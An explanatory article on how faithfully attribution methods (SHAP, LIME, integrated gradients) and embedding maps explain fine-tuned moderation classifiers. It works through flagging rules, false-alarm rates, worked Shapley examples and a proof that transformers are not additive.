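# How faithfully attribution scores and embedding maps explain fine-tuned text classifiers

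## Fine-tuned classifiers, flagged users and two kinds of explanation

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model trained at length on general text, then more briefly on labelled examples, to sort texts into classes such as "harassment" or "asks for personal information". Companies use these classifiers where there is too much text for people to read. Roblox (2025), for instance, reports that users of its gaming platform send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. The classifier scores each text, and texts or users whose scores pass a threshold are flagged for a reviewer, the analyst or moderator who decides what to do. The reviewer often also sees an explanation, which may be the words that raised the score or a map that shows the flagged text as a dot among others. Researchers call both kinds post-hoc explanations because software computes them after training, without changing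 the model.

### From a message to a flag

ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, describes one such classifier. Roblox fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual language model, to detect messages that share or ask for personal information. The message "What school do you go to" contains no personal data but asks for some, so a safety team would want to know about it.

A classifier first splits this message into about six tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special markers at the ends. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so the vector for "school" comes to depend on the words around it. At the end, the classifier takes a single vector, h, called the embedding, to represent the whole text. In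 the standard version of BERT, a widely used model from Google, h has 768 numbers.

The final layer is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

The total, z, is the score in log odds. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability, so a score of 0 corresponds to 50%, 2.2 to about 90% and 4.6 to about 99%. Given the embedding h, the decision is a weighted sum that anyone could check. The embedding is harder to explain, because its individual numbers need not mean anything to a person and it depends on the words through many nonlinear layers.

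Fine-tuning sets the weights of the final layer, and usually adjusts the layers beneath it, until the scores fit the labels. The model can use any features that separate the labelled examples, whether or not the labellers had those features in mind.

The embedding's source depends on the type of model. In encoders such as BERT, every token can draw on the whole text, and developers normally use the vector of a marker at the start, as *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) does. ModernBERT is a later encoder with longer contexts and newer components, one of a family of updates that *NeoMME* (2026) traces. Decoders such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma were developed for text generation, and each token draws only on the tokens before it. Only the last real token's vector depends on the full text, so the classifier uses that one,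 as *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) describes. Some developers skip the new final layer. For example, *CoPE* (2025) presents a fine-tuned Gemma model that takes a policy and a text and outputs a single token, 0 or 1.

Encoders are still common in this kind of work, although decoders get most of the research attention. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) report in *Seq vs Seq* that BERT's standard version was downloaded 90 million times in March 2025. They trained pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data with the same recipe, and the encoders did better at classification. They also trained a decoder with a billion parameters further as an encoder, but an encoder with 400 million parameters was still better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

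*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a current, full-scale system for classifying logged conversations with AI assistants. Linear layers turn the vector of a message's last token into 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and by default the system flags a message if any score reaches 0.5. Teams can adjust this threshold to suit the number of cases their reviewers can handle. On the developers' own benchmark, the classifier catches 78.6% of harmful requests when the threshold is set to flag at most 5% of safe ones, well above the other open models they tested.

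The share of flags that are false alarms depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, then at those error rates the reviewer's queue would hold about 79 harmful requests and up to 495 safe ones, so roughly six in seven flags could be false alarms.

### From message scores to a flag on a user

Reviewers often have to decide about an account rather than a message, so some rule has to combine the message scores. The simplest is to take the maximum. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, counted an account as abusive if any one of its comments over 18 months scored above 0.9 on a toxicity classifier from Google. This gave 929,000 accounts. They were 3.1% of all accounts but wrote a third of all comments, while toxic comments made up only 0.8% of what people posted. Part of that imbalance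 probably comes from the rule itself, because every further comment is another chance to cross the line. Raters also judged only 79% of a sample of comments above 0.9 to be toxic, so some accounts presumably owe the label to a classifier error. (Requiring up to five such comments did not change the study's results.)

A user's mean score does not grow with the number of messages, but a rare high-scoring message barely changes it. A single message with a probability of 0.95 among 199 messages at 0.02 raises the mean from 0.020 to about 0.025, which no sensible threshold would pick out. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024), a study of Reddit users whose communities the site had banned, keeps the mean alongside the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each user's scores.

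A count is a compromise between the two. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) test a count rule from earlier work on grooming, in which an adult gradually builds a child's trust to exploit it. A fine-tuned BERT model scores overlapping windows of 50 messages, and the system raises an alarm once the number of positive windows among the last ten passes a threshold, which they set to five.

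Roblox's own grooming detector, Sentinel, uses a less common rule that scores each message by comparing its embedding with stored examples of harmful and benign chat, rather than through a linear layer. It then measures the skewness of each user's scores, which is high when a few scores are much larger than the rest. Roblox chose skewness because averaging would hide the rare harmful messages. Sentinel also corrects for volume so that it doesn't flag users just for sending many messages.

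The effect of volume is larger than intuition suggests. Take a user who writes 200 messages, all harmless, on a platform that uses the maximum rule. Let the classifier wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless messages, and let its errors be independent of each other. Each message escapes a flag with probability 0.995, so all 200 escape with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one flag is

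1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A classifier that correctly classifies 99.5% of harmless messages would thus flag about 63% of harmless users who write 200 messages. The chance is about 10% for someone who writes 20 messages and above 99% for someone who writes 1,000. Requiring three flagged messages instead of one lowers the chance to about 8% at 200 messages, but it is still 88% at 1,000. To keep the maximum rule and flag only 0.5% of people who write 200 harmless messages, the platform would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 40,000 per message.

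Independence is a strong assumption here, since one person's messages share topics, habits and dialect. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses the same formula for several classifiers that monitor one system, and notes that without independence the combined rate can lie anywhere between the largest single rate and the sum of them all. For the 200 messages, that range is 0.5% to 100%. If errors cluster, fewer harmless users get flagged, but those who do are flagged repeatedly. That could easily happen to someone whose everyday phrasing resembles the harmful training examples.

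Related systems have similar problems. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) studied reports by other users rather than classifier flags, and found that people who ask more questions also receive more valid reports (a correlation of 0.49). *Filter-then-Verify* (2026) examined an email detector that combines a text classifier with an analysis of who writes to whom. It found that simply adding up the component scores let volume dominate, so the system flagged administrators who send company-wide announcements.

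An explanation of one message is therefore of limited use to a reviewer examining a user's case. Suppose the screen shows the user's highest-scoring message with the word "school" highlighted. The highlight may explain well why that message scored 2.2, but it leaves out the other 199 messages, without which an accidental flag would have been unlikely. Under a count rule that requires five messages above a threshold, no single message is necessary to flag a user who has six. Under a mean, each message's score has a weight of one two-hundredth. Skewness also depends on the harmless messages, because the high scores stand out against them. To explain why the user was flagged, a tool would have to show the rule, the number of messages it covered and the scores that mattered, and only then the words inside each message. The second version of Sentinel goes some way towards this, since it lets a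 reviewer see what surfaced a case, according to ROOST.

### Attributions and embedding maps

An attribution is a number that represents how much a word or token contributed to the score. For "What school do you go to", a method might give "school" 1.8, "you" 0.5 and the other words values close to zero, and the review tool would colour "school" darkest. Well-known methods include LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among contributors. Each number is relative to a baseline, which is how the method represents a word's absence, such as by substituting a mask token or deleting the word. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) applied integrated gradients to a classifier of film reviews. In "The beautiful images and solemn words", the method ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Most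 readers would probably have picked "beautiful" too, so the ranking is easy to believe whether or not it is right.

An embedding map shows many texts at once, each as a dot on a plane. A projection method such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP makes the map by reducing each text's embedding from hundreds of numbers to two. If the dots are coloured by label, a reviewer might see a flagged message in the middle of a cluster of known violations and take that as support for the flag. But the map doesn't contain the message's words or the final layer's weights, and the vectors it plots may not be the ones the final layer used. Crothers and colleagues made their UMAP maps by averaging the output of the model's second-last layer over all tokens, a method they describe as common practice.

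### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

In an invented example, an explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A message contains a slur and the word "finna", a form of "going to" that is common in African American English. The tool highlights the slur, which convinces the reviewer because a harassment classifier should react to slurs. But many messages in this dialect carried the label "harassment" in the training data, and the model learned the dialect as a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the label there without being what the label means. Counterfactual edits, in which someone changes the text and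 reruns the model, would reveal this. Replacing the slur with a neutral noun lowers the score only from 2.2 to 2.0. Keeping the slur but changing "finna" to "going to" lowers it to −0.7, which removes the flag. The score therefore depends much more on "finna" than on the highlighted slur. The highlighting also does harm beyond this message, because it gives the reviewer no reason to suspect that the classifier is flagging harmless messages from other people who write this way.

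In Jacovi and Goldberg's courtroom version, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. This seems right, because an explanation that looked absurd would at least put the judge on guard.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful, and neither does checking whether they make better decisions with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision.

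Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no standard definition of a model's "reasoning process". Heat-maps over words, for example, rest on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently, which fails for a phrase like "not bad". An explanation is also simpler than the model it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to establish for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to be useful.

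Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, are more pessimistic about post-hoc methods. They see the problem as structural, because ordinary training never makes the explanation a valid guide to how the model works. Attributions often measure only how the output responds to small changes to the input. A simple classifier may also recover a property from a model's embeddings that the model doesn't use. The same caution seems to apply to clusters on an embedding map. Madsen and colleagues build models designed to be interpretable from the start, so they have a stake in this argument. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that claims of inherent interpretability also need testing.

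### What a reviewer may want to know

A reviewer looking at a flagged message may want to know what moved the score, whether the flag is correct, or what the sender intended. These questions have different answers even for a simple message like "What school do you go to". The word "school" may have moved the score. The flag is correct because the message asks for personal information. The sender may be a twelve-year-old looking for classmates or an adult looking for a child.

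Even a faithful explanation of the model covers only what moved the score. The classifier computes its score from the input alone, so if two people send the same text, both get the same score and, apart from random variation in the method, the same explanation. *CST* (2026), a paper on moderating web discussions, gives the example of the message "I agree", which supports excluding someone when it answers a call for exclusion and opposes it when it answers an objection to that call. A classifier that scores each message on its own cannot tell these apart, and no list of important words will help. Developers can add context to the input, as Ovalle and colleagues do with the earlier turns of a conversation, but the explanation still cannot account for anything the input leaves out.

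Whether a classification is correct also depends on a policy and on the people who apply it. Ovalle and colleagues labelled much of their training data with a jury of language models, whose labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. A model could reproduce the jury's labels perfectly and still differ from a human majority on more than one message in ten.

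Knowing what moved the score can still help a reviewer judge a flag. A reviewer who learns that the score rested on "finna" has good reason to disregard the score and read the message afresh. The message may be harassment anyway, since a classifier can reach the right answer from a bad cue.

Intent is even harder to infer from an explanation. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) studies detectors that score how unusual each worker's day looks in simulated office logs. A high score can mean that the day was unusual for that worker, that the worker differs from the people in the training data, or that the log contains entries that are hard to predict. Angdembay holds that an alert is not evidence of misconduct, and that an explanation of the score is not a finding about anyone's intent. Roblox leaves judgements about intent to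 people. Its system does not flag a user for a single message that resembles grooming. When a pattern of such messages does lead to a flag, trained analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts, investigate the case.

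## How attribution methods score the words of a text

For a classifier that only adds up weights for words, attributions are easy to compute. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, an example from the software's documentation, uses such a model to classify film reviews. If a word has the value xᵢ in a review (roughly, how often it occurs) and the weight βᵢ in the model, its attribution is

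φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where E[xᵢ] is the word's average value across reviews. Absent words get attributions too. A review without the word "awful" has a below-average value for it, which counts slightly in the review's favour.

A word's effect on a fine-tuned classifier depends on the words around it, so the word has no fixed weight that an attribution method could read off. The method has to rerun the classifier on altered texts or measure how its score responds to small changes inside the model. It also needs a rule for dividing credit between words that act together.

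### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a text, the players are its d words and the winnings are the classifier's score. A coalition S is a set of words that stay visible while the software hides the rest. The value function v(S) is the score of the text with only those words visible. The Shapley value of word i is

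φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S.

The second bracket is the word's marginal contribution, or how much the score changes when word i joins the words in S. The first bracket is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* using random orders. If someone uncovers the words one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when word i appears. In a three-word text, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the other two words alone, and 1/3 when S contains both.

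Shapley values have three properties that make them attractive as explanations:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the fully hidden text.
- Symmetry: if two words make the same difference to every coalition, they get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the score gets zero.

Shapley proved that only his formula has these properties and is also linear, meaning that if one score is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted this result to machine learning and introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that, among methods that explain a score as a constant plus one number per feature, only Shapley values meet a similar set of conditions.

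This uniqueness holds only for a given value function. To define that function, someone has to decide what the classifier sees in place of a hidden word, and different choices give different values. The result also doesn't establish that a sum describes the classifier well. The next section describes a proof that addresses that question.

### Two words, either of which is enough

Suppose a classifier for personal information scores the message "Which street, which school?" The log odds are −3 if both "street" and "school" are masked, and 2 if at least one is visible. The platform flags any message with log odds above 0. The word "which" has no effect on the log odds, so its attribution score is zero.

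"Street" appears before "school" in half of all orders. In those orders, adding "street" raises the score from −3 to 2, a contribution of 5, and adding "school" then contributes 0. In the other half, "school" contributes 5 and "street" contributes 0. Each word's average contribution is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Adding both averages to the starting score gives the final score, −3 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 2.

Deleting either "street" or "school" alone leaves the message's score at 2, and the message stays flagged unless both words are deleted. A reviewer who sees 2.5 on "street" might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the message would score −0.5 without it and escape the flag.

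Another classifier could score 2 only when both words are visible, and −3 otherwise. The second word to appear then always contributes 5, so the Shapley values are again 2.5 each, but with this classifier deleting either word removes the flag. The reviewer would see the same screen for both classifiers, and so couldn't tell from the attributions alone which edits would remove the flag.

The baseline can also change the words' attribution scores, even when the message, the classifier and the flag stay the same. In the example where one word is enough for the classifier, the software could replace hidden words with something other than a mask token. If the fully hidden message then scored 0 instead of −3, there would be only 2 points to divide, and each word would get 1.

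### What the classifier sees in place of a hidden word

The effect of the baseline can be this large with a real classifier. By default, SHAP replaces hidden tokens with the model's own mask token, or with "..." if the model has none, as is common for decoders. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, another example from the documentation, compares both replacements on the sentence "I like this movie." The classifier, a small relative of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, gives the full sentence log odds of 5.16 for positive sentiment. Replacing "like this" with mask tokens lowers the log odds by 4.56, to 0.60, while replacing the same words with "..." lowers them by only 0.94, to 4.22.

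The second result is also odd, because a score of 4.22 means that the classifier considers "I ...movie." about 98.5% likely to be positive, though the sentence contains no praise. Mask tokens are not obviously neutral either. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) that BERT's mask token plays no part in fine-tuning. The classifier learned the token's role in general training, where the task was to guess hidden words, and was never taught which class a masked text should have.

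In SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example*, which explains a BERT model that classifies text into six emotions, a fully masked text gets a probability of 0.28 for anger and 0.13 for sadness. Another fully masked text gets 0.23 and 0.15, presumably because it has a different number of masks. SHAP measures every attribution in the example relative to the score of a fully masked text.

Lundberg and Lee intended a different definition, in which v(S) is the expected score given the visible words. In principle, computing it means filling the gaps with many plausible words and averaging the scores. For "What ___ do you go to", plausible fillers include "school", "gym" and "church", and the average score might stay fairly high because the rest of the sentence is already a request for personal information. "School" would then get less credit than under a mask token. Such averages are difficult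 to estimate, so software usually takes a shortcut. SHAP's text tool uses a single replacement instead of averaging.

Other definitions fill the gaps from the data regardless of the visible words. According to Sarpong and Commey, the resulting score matches the expected score given the visible words only when features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight such variants on tabular data, partly with professional fraud analysts. A later section covers the results.

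### KernelSHAP and Partition SHAP

The exact formula for Shapley values requires running the classifier once for every coalition. Each word is either visible or hidden, so a text of d words has 2ᵈ coalitions. A six-word message needs 64 runs, twenty words need about a million, and fifty need about 10¹⁵, which would take over 35,000 years at a thousand runs per second. Software therefore estimates Shapley values from far fewer runs.

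KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It hides random sets of words, records the score each time, and fits the formula

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

to the results, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The regression minimises the squared errors, and each altered text with k visible words counts with the weight

π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

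where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. For a six-word text, the weight is 0.167 if one or five words are visible, 0.042 for two or four, and 0.028 for three. Texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty therefore count most, since they come closest to isolating a single word. At k = 0 and k = d the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the fully hidden text and the full text exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all 2ᵈ coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values. With a sample of coalitions, it gives an estimate that varies somewhat from run to run.

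In the two-word example, the words interact, so the regression cannot fit every score. The constant φ₀ must be −3, and φ₁ and φ₂ must add up to 5. Each text with one visible word scores 2, which would require a coefficient of 5 for that word. The coefficients can't both be 5, so the best compromise is 2.5 each. The fitted formula then predicts −0.5 for a text with one visible word, 2.5 points below the classifier's score of 2. A tool could report this error next to the attributions to warn the reviewer that the words' effects do not simply add up.

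Partition SHAP needs fewer runs because it groups the words first. The software arranges the tokens of a text in a tree, so that neighbouring tokens form small groups and small groups form larger ones. It divides the credit between the largest groups, then between the parts of each group, down to single tokens. For example, in a four-word text A B C D with the groups AB and CD, the software keeps C and D either both visible or both hidden when it divides the credit between A and B, so it never scores the text with only A and C visible. With a balanced tree, the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 64 tokens needs thousands of runs rather than about 10¹⁹.

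The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that takes groups into account and can differ from them. Suppose the score is −3 when none of three words is visible and 2 when at least one is, so that any one of them is enough for the flag. Each word's Shapley value is then 5/3, or about 1.67. If the tree puts the first two words in one group and the third in another, each group gets 2.5. The first two words get 1.25 each, while the third gets the full 2.5. The third word looks twice as important as either of the others, although all three have the same effect on the classifier.

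The SHAP software uses Partition SHAP in its examples for fine-tuned text classifiers, so this method is probably behind many highlighted texts labelled only "SHAP". In the film review example, it took about eight seconds per review, with each review cut to 500 characters. When the allowed number of runs is too small to reach single tokens, the software leaves the credit on a group of tokens, according to SHAP's *Partition explainer*. In one film review, the four tokens of the phrase "it is to good" share an attribution of 1.448. Most of that probably belongs to "good", but the software stopped before separating the tokens, so a reader would see all four in the same colour.

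### Tokens, log odds and probabilities

Classifiers take tokens as input, and a single word can be split into several tokens. In the emotion example, one text consists of the tokens "i", "didn", "t", "feel" and "humiliated". The classifier gives sadness a probability of 0.996, up from 0.13 for the masked text. The token "humiliated" contributes 0.855 to that increase, while "didn" contributes 0.009 and "t" contributes 0.001. A person would read the text as a denial, but if the attributions are right, the negation barely affected the classifier's prediction, which would be useful for a reviewer to know. Because "didn" and "t" have separate scores, the display has to combine them before anyone can judge the word as a whole.

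Adding up the token scores is the simplest repair. Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021), in *BERT meets Shapley*, instead hide whole words from the start. Their tool, TransSHAP, splits a tweet into words and lets KernelSHAP choose which to hide. It then passes each altered text through BERT's tokenizer and the classifier, and returns the resulting probabilities to KernelSHAP. They acknowledge that the random alterations can produce ungrammatical or unintelligible sentences, so the classifier's scores for them may mean little. They also surveyed 38 people, mostly researchers and doctoral students, about which of three displays they preferred, which does not test faithfulness. About 54% ranked LIME's first, 40% TransSHAP's and 6% SHAP's.

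A developer must also choose whether to explain log odds or probabilities. SHAP explains the probabilities of a standard text classifier by default. The choice matters because the same change in log odds changes the probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1. A word that raises the log odds from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the probability, but one that raises them from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02.

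The film review example explains the same two reviews on both scales. In the second review, the largest attribution for the probability is 0.164, for "Worth", which counts towards a positive verdict. For the log odds it is −1.739, for "but", which counts against one. A reviewer who looked only at the darkest word would thus get opposite impressions from the same classifier and the same text. (Some of the difference may come from Partition SHAP, which grouped the tokens differently in the two runs.)

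Efficiency makes Shapley values add up to the classifier's output in either log odds or probabilities, so additivity isn't quite the right reason to choose log odds, though SHAP's developers give it in that example. The emotion example supports log odds better, because independent pieces of evidence add in log odds, whereas the effect of each piece on a probability depends on how certain the classifier already is. Log odds therefore seem the better default for explaining what moved a score, although reviewers may find probabilities easier to read.

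### LIME

LIME is older than SHAP and also fits a linear formula to altered texts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier by approximating it near one input. The software removes random words from the text, records the classifier's probability each time, and chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the altered text z, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is a weight that shrinks as the distance D between z and the original text x grows. The width σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. The last term, Ω, limits the explanation to K words so that a person can understand it. The software selects the K words and then fits their coefficients, which serve as the attributions.

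LIME assumes that the classifier is close to linear in the neighbourhood of the text, and its attributions can depend heavily on the size of that neighbourhood, which is set by σ. In the two-word example, a very small σ gives almost no weight to the text with both words hidden. The remaining texts all score 2, so both words get an attribution of about zero. If σ is so large that all four combinations count equally, each word gets 2.5, as in SHAP, but the constant is −1.75 rather than −3, so the formula predicts 3.25 for the full message instead of 2. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME because its weights are chosen by a rule of thumb and its attributions need not add up to the score. KernelSHAP is in effect LIME with the weights changed to fix this.

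Both attributions are correct, but they measure different things. The attribution of zero reflects that removing either word alone changes nothing, and the attribution of 2.5 reflects that the words jointly account for 5 points. A reviewer would need to know which of these the tool was set up to measure.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave an early example of how word scores can reveal a classifier's shortcut. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that was not apparent from its accuracy. The case suited LIME because the shortcut consisted of single words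 that readers could easily recognise as irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations cannot show some kinds of behaviour. For example, a list of image regions cannot show that a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone. A classifier that reacts to a message's length or general style would presumably pose the same problem.

### Gradient methods

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, but they require much less computation. Each token enters the model as a vector, xᵢ. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) is a vector that gives how fast the score f would change if each number in xᵢ changed slightly. A single backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all tokens.

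A gradient for one token in standard BERT has 768 numbers, so a developer has to reduce it to one. A common choice is its length:

sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖

Gradient saliency assumes that a token matters if a small change in its vector would change the classifier's score. Its token scores have no sign, so they can't distinguish words that raise the classifier's score from words that lower it. Some developers instead average the 768 numbers in each token's gradient, which keeps a sign but lets positive and negative entries cancel.

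A second method, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the vector itself:

sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

This would be the token's exact contribution if the score were linear in the vectors and a vector of zeros stood for an absent word. Neither condition holds for BERT, because the score is far from linear and no word has a vector of zeros.

Both methods also fail when the score has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. To see this in the two-word example, let s and t be the amounts of "street" and "school" in the message, each from 0 to 1, and let the score be

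f(s, t) = −3 + 5 × min(1, s + t)

The actual message has s = t = 1. The score stops rising once s + t reaches 1, so a slight change to either amount doesn't affect it. Both gradients are therefore zero, and both methods give the words attributions of zero even though the score is 5 points above the baseline.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this. The method starts from a baseline b, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

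IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(b + α(x − b)) dα

In the example, s and t rise together from 0. Both gradients are 5 until the halfway point and 0 after it, so each word gets 5 × ½ = 2.5. In practice, the software approximates the integral with an average over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 runs of the model. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), as Shapley values do.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input one half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. They call the preference between these answers "somewhat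 subjective".

The researchers who introduced integrated gradients argued that it is the natural choice within a family of similar methods. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that it is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a given class of methods. These proofs, like those for SHAP, don't establish which baseline a developer should use.

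For text, integrated gradients also assumes that the points along the line are meaningful inputs. A point halfway between the vectors for a mask token and "school" corresponds to no word, and nothing like it appeared in the classifier's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros as the baseline and advise developers to check that the classifier's score for it is close to zero. Bastings and colleagues list several alternatives in use, including the average vector and the vectors for masked, unknown and padding tokens.

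These choices affect the results. Bastings and colleagues applied four methods to one film review sentence and one BERT model. The token "eastwood" got the highest score from the length of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good or bad reviews could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreements often reflect the methods' different assumptions and need not reveal anything about the model. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which method, if any, would have identified a name the model relied on. Testing that requires a model whose cues are known in advance.

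### From single texts to lists of top words

To learn which words generally affect a classifier most, teams often average the attributions over many texts and list the words with the highest means. The SHAP software can do this in one line of code. In the emotion example, its developers chart the words with the greatest effect on "joy" across three texts, and advise using more texts for a better summary.

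More texts reduce the noise, but they don't restore the context that averaging removes. In the second film review, "but" has an attribution of −1.739 in one place and 0.096 in another. Their mean, about −0.82, is close to neither value. If a word raised the score by 2 in half of its uses and lowered it by 2 in the other half, its mean would be zero and it would drop off the list, although it affected the score every time. Averaging absolute values would keep it on the list but hide whether it raised or lowered the score. In the example with "street" and "school", a list could show a mean of 2.5 for both words without showing that one can replace the other.

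Word frequency also complicates ranking words by their average attribution. Suppose a team runs the harassment classifier that learned "finna" as a shortcut on 10,000 messages. "Finna" occurs in 50 of them with an average attribution of 2.7, while "you" occurs in 6,000 with an average of 0.05. Averaged over all messages, "finna" gets 0.0135 and "you" gets 0.03, so the shortcut ranks below a word that hardly matters. Averaging only over messages that contain the word puts "finna" far ahead, but it also lifts any rare word that happened to get a high score once. A list should at least state which average it uses and how often each word occurred.

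Ribeiro and colleagues propose SP-LIME as an alternative to averaging. It selects a small, varied set of texts and shows the full explanation for each, so the words stay in context. Sarpong and Commey describe another alternative, SAGE, which applies Shapley values to the classifier's accuracy across a dataset instead of to individual scores. This difference can matter to a review team because a word that raises the scores of harmful and harmless messages alike may have a high mean attribution yet contribute nothing to telling them apart.

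## What proofs say about attribution scores

Shapley's proof does not show whether a sum of word scores describes a classifier well. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves, at least in a simplified setting, that no such sum can be exact for transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, GPT and most current language models.

### Why five copies of a word count no more than one

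An additive model gives each token a weight and adds up the weights:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

A token's weight can depend on its position but not on the other tokens. Suppose "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 in every position. A text with only one "perfect" then scores b + 1.5, and a text with only five copies of it scores b + 7.5.

A transformer with a single layer computes a vector for each token and takes a weighted average of these vectors. The weights come from the softmax function, which takes an attention score for each token and divides its exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights always add up to one. Five copies of "perfect" have the same vector v and the same attention score s, so each copy gets the weight

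eˢ / (5eˢ) = 1/5

and the average is 5 × (1/5) × v = v. A single copy gets a weight of 1, and the average is again v. The rest of the model uses only this average and the token's own initial vector, which is also the same in both texts. The output is therefore identical for one copy and for five, while the additive score rises by 6. No setting of the transformer's parameters can remove this conflict. The only additive models that escape it are trivial ones, whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

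The argument also works for decoders and for layers that run several attention operations in parallel, because they too average identical vectors. Leemann and colleagues extend it to deeper models by induction. After the first layer, every position holds the same vector, whatever the number of copies, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

### How far the proof applies to real classifiers

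The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. Real models add them to the token vectors, so five copies of "perfect" no longer have identical vectors. The proof also treats BERT's start marker as an ordinary token, but every BERT input begins with that marker, so a real input never consists of a single repeated token.

Leemann and colleagues argue that positional embeddings make no practical difference. They reason that, to produce a sum, the later parts of the model would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, far beyond what they think networks of this size can represent. This argument seems weaker than the proof. If every token gets equal attention, the start marker's share is 1/(n + 1), which gives the length of the text. A later step could recover the sum by dividing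 the average by this share, and a network can approximate division, a smooth function, without memorising texts. Support for the claim that real classifiers are not additive therefore comes mainly from tests.

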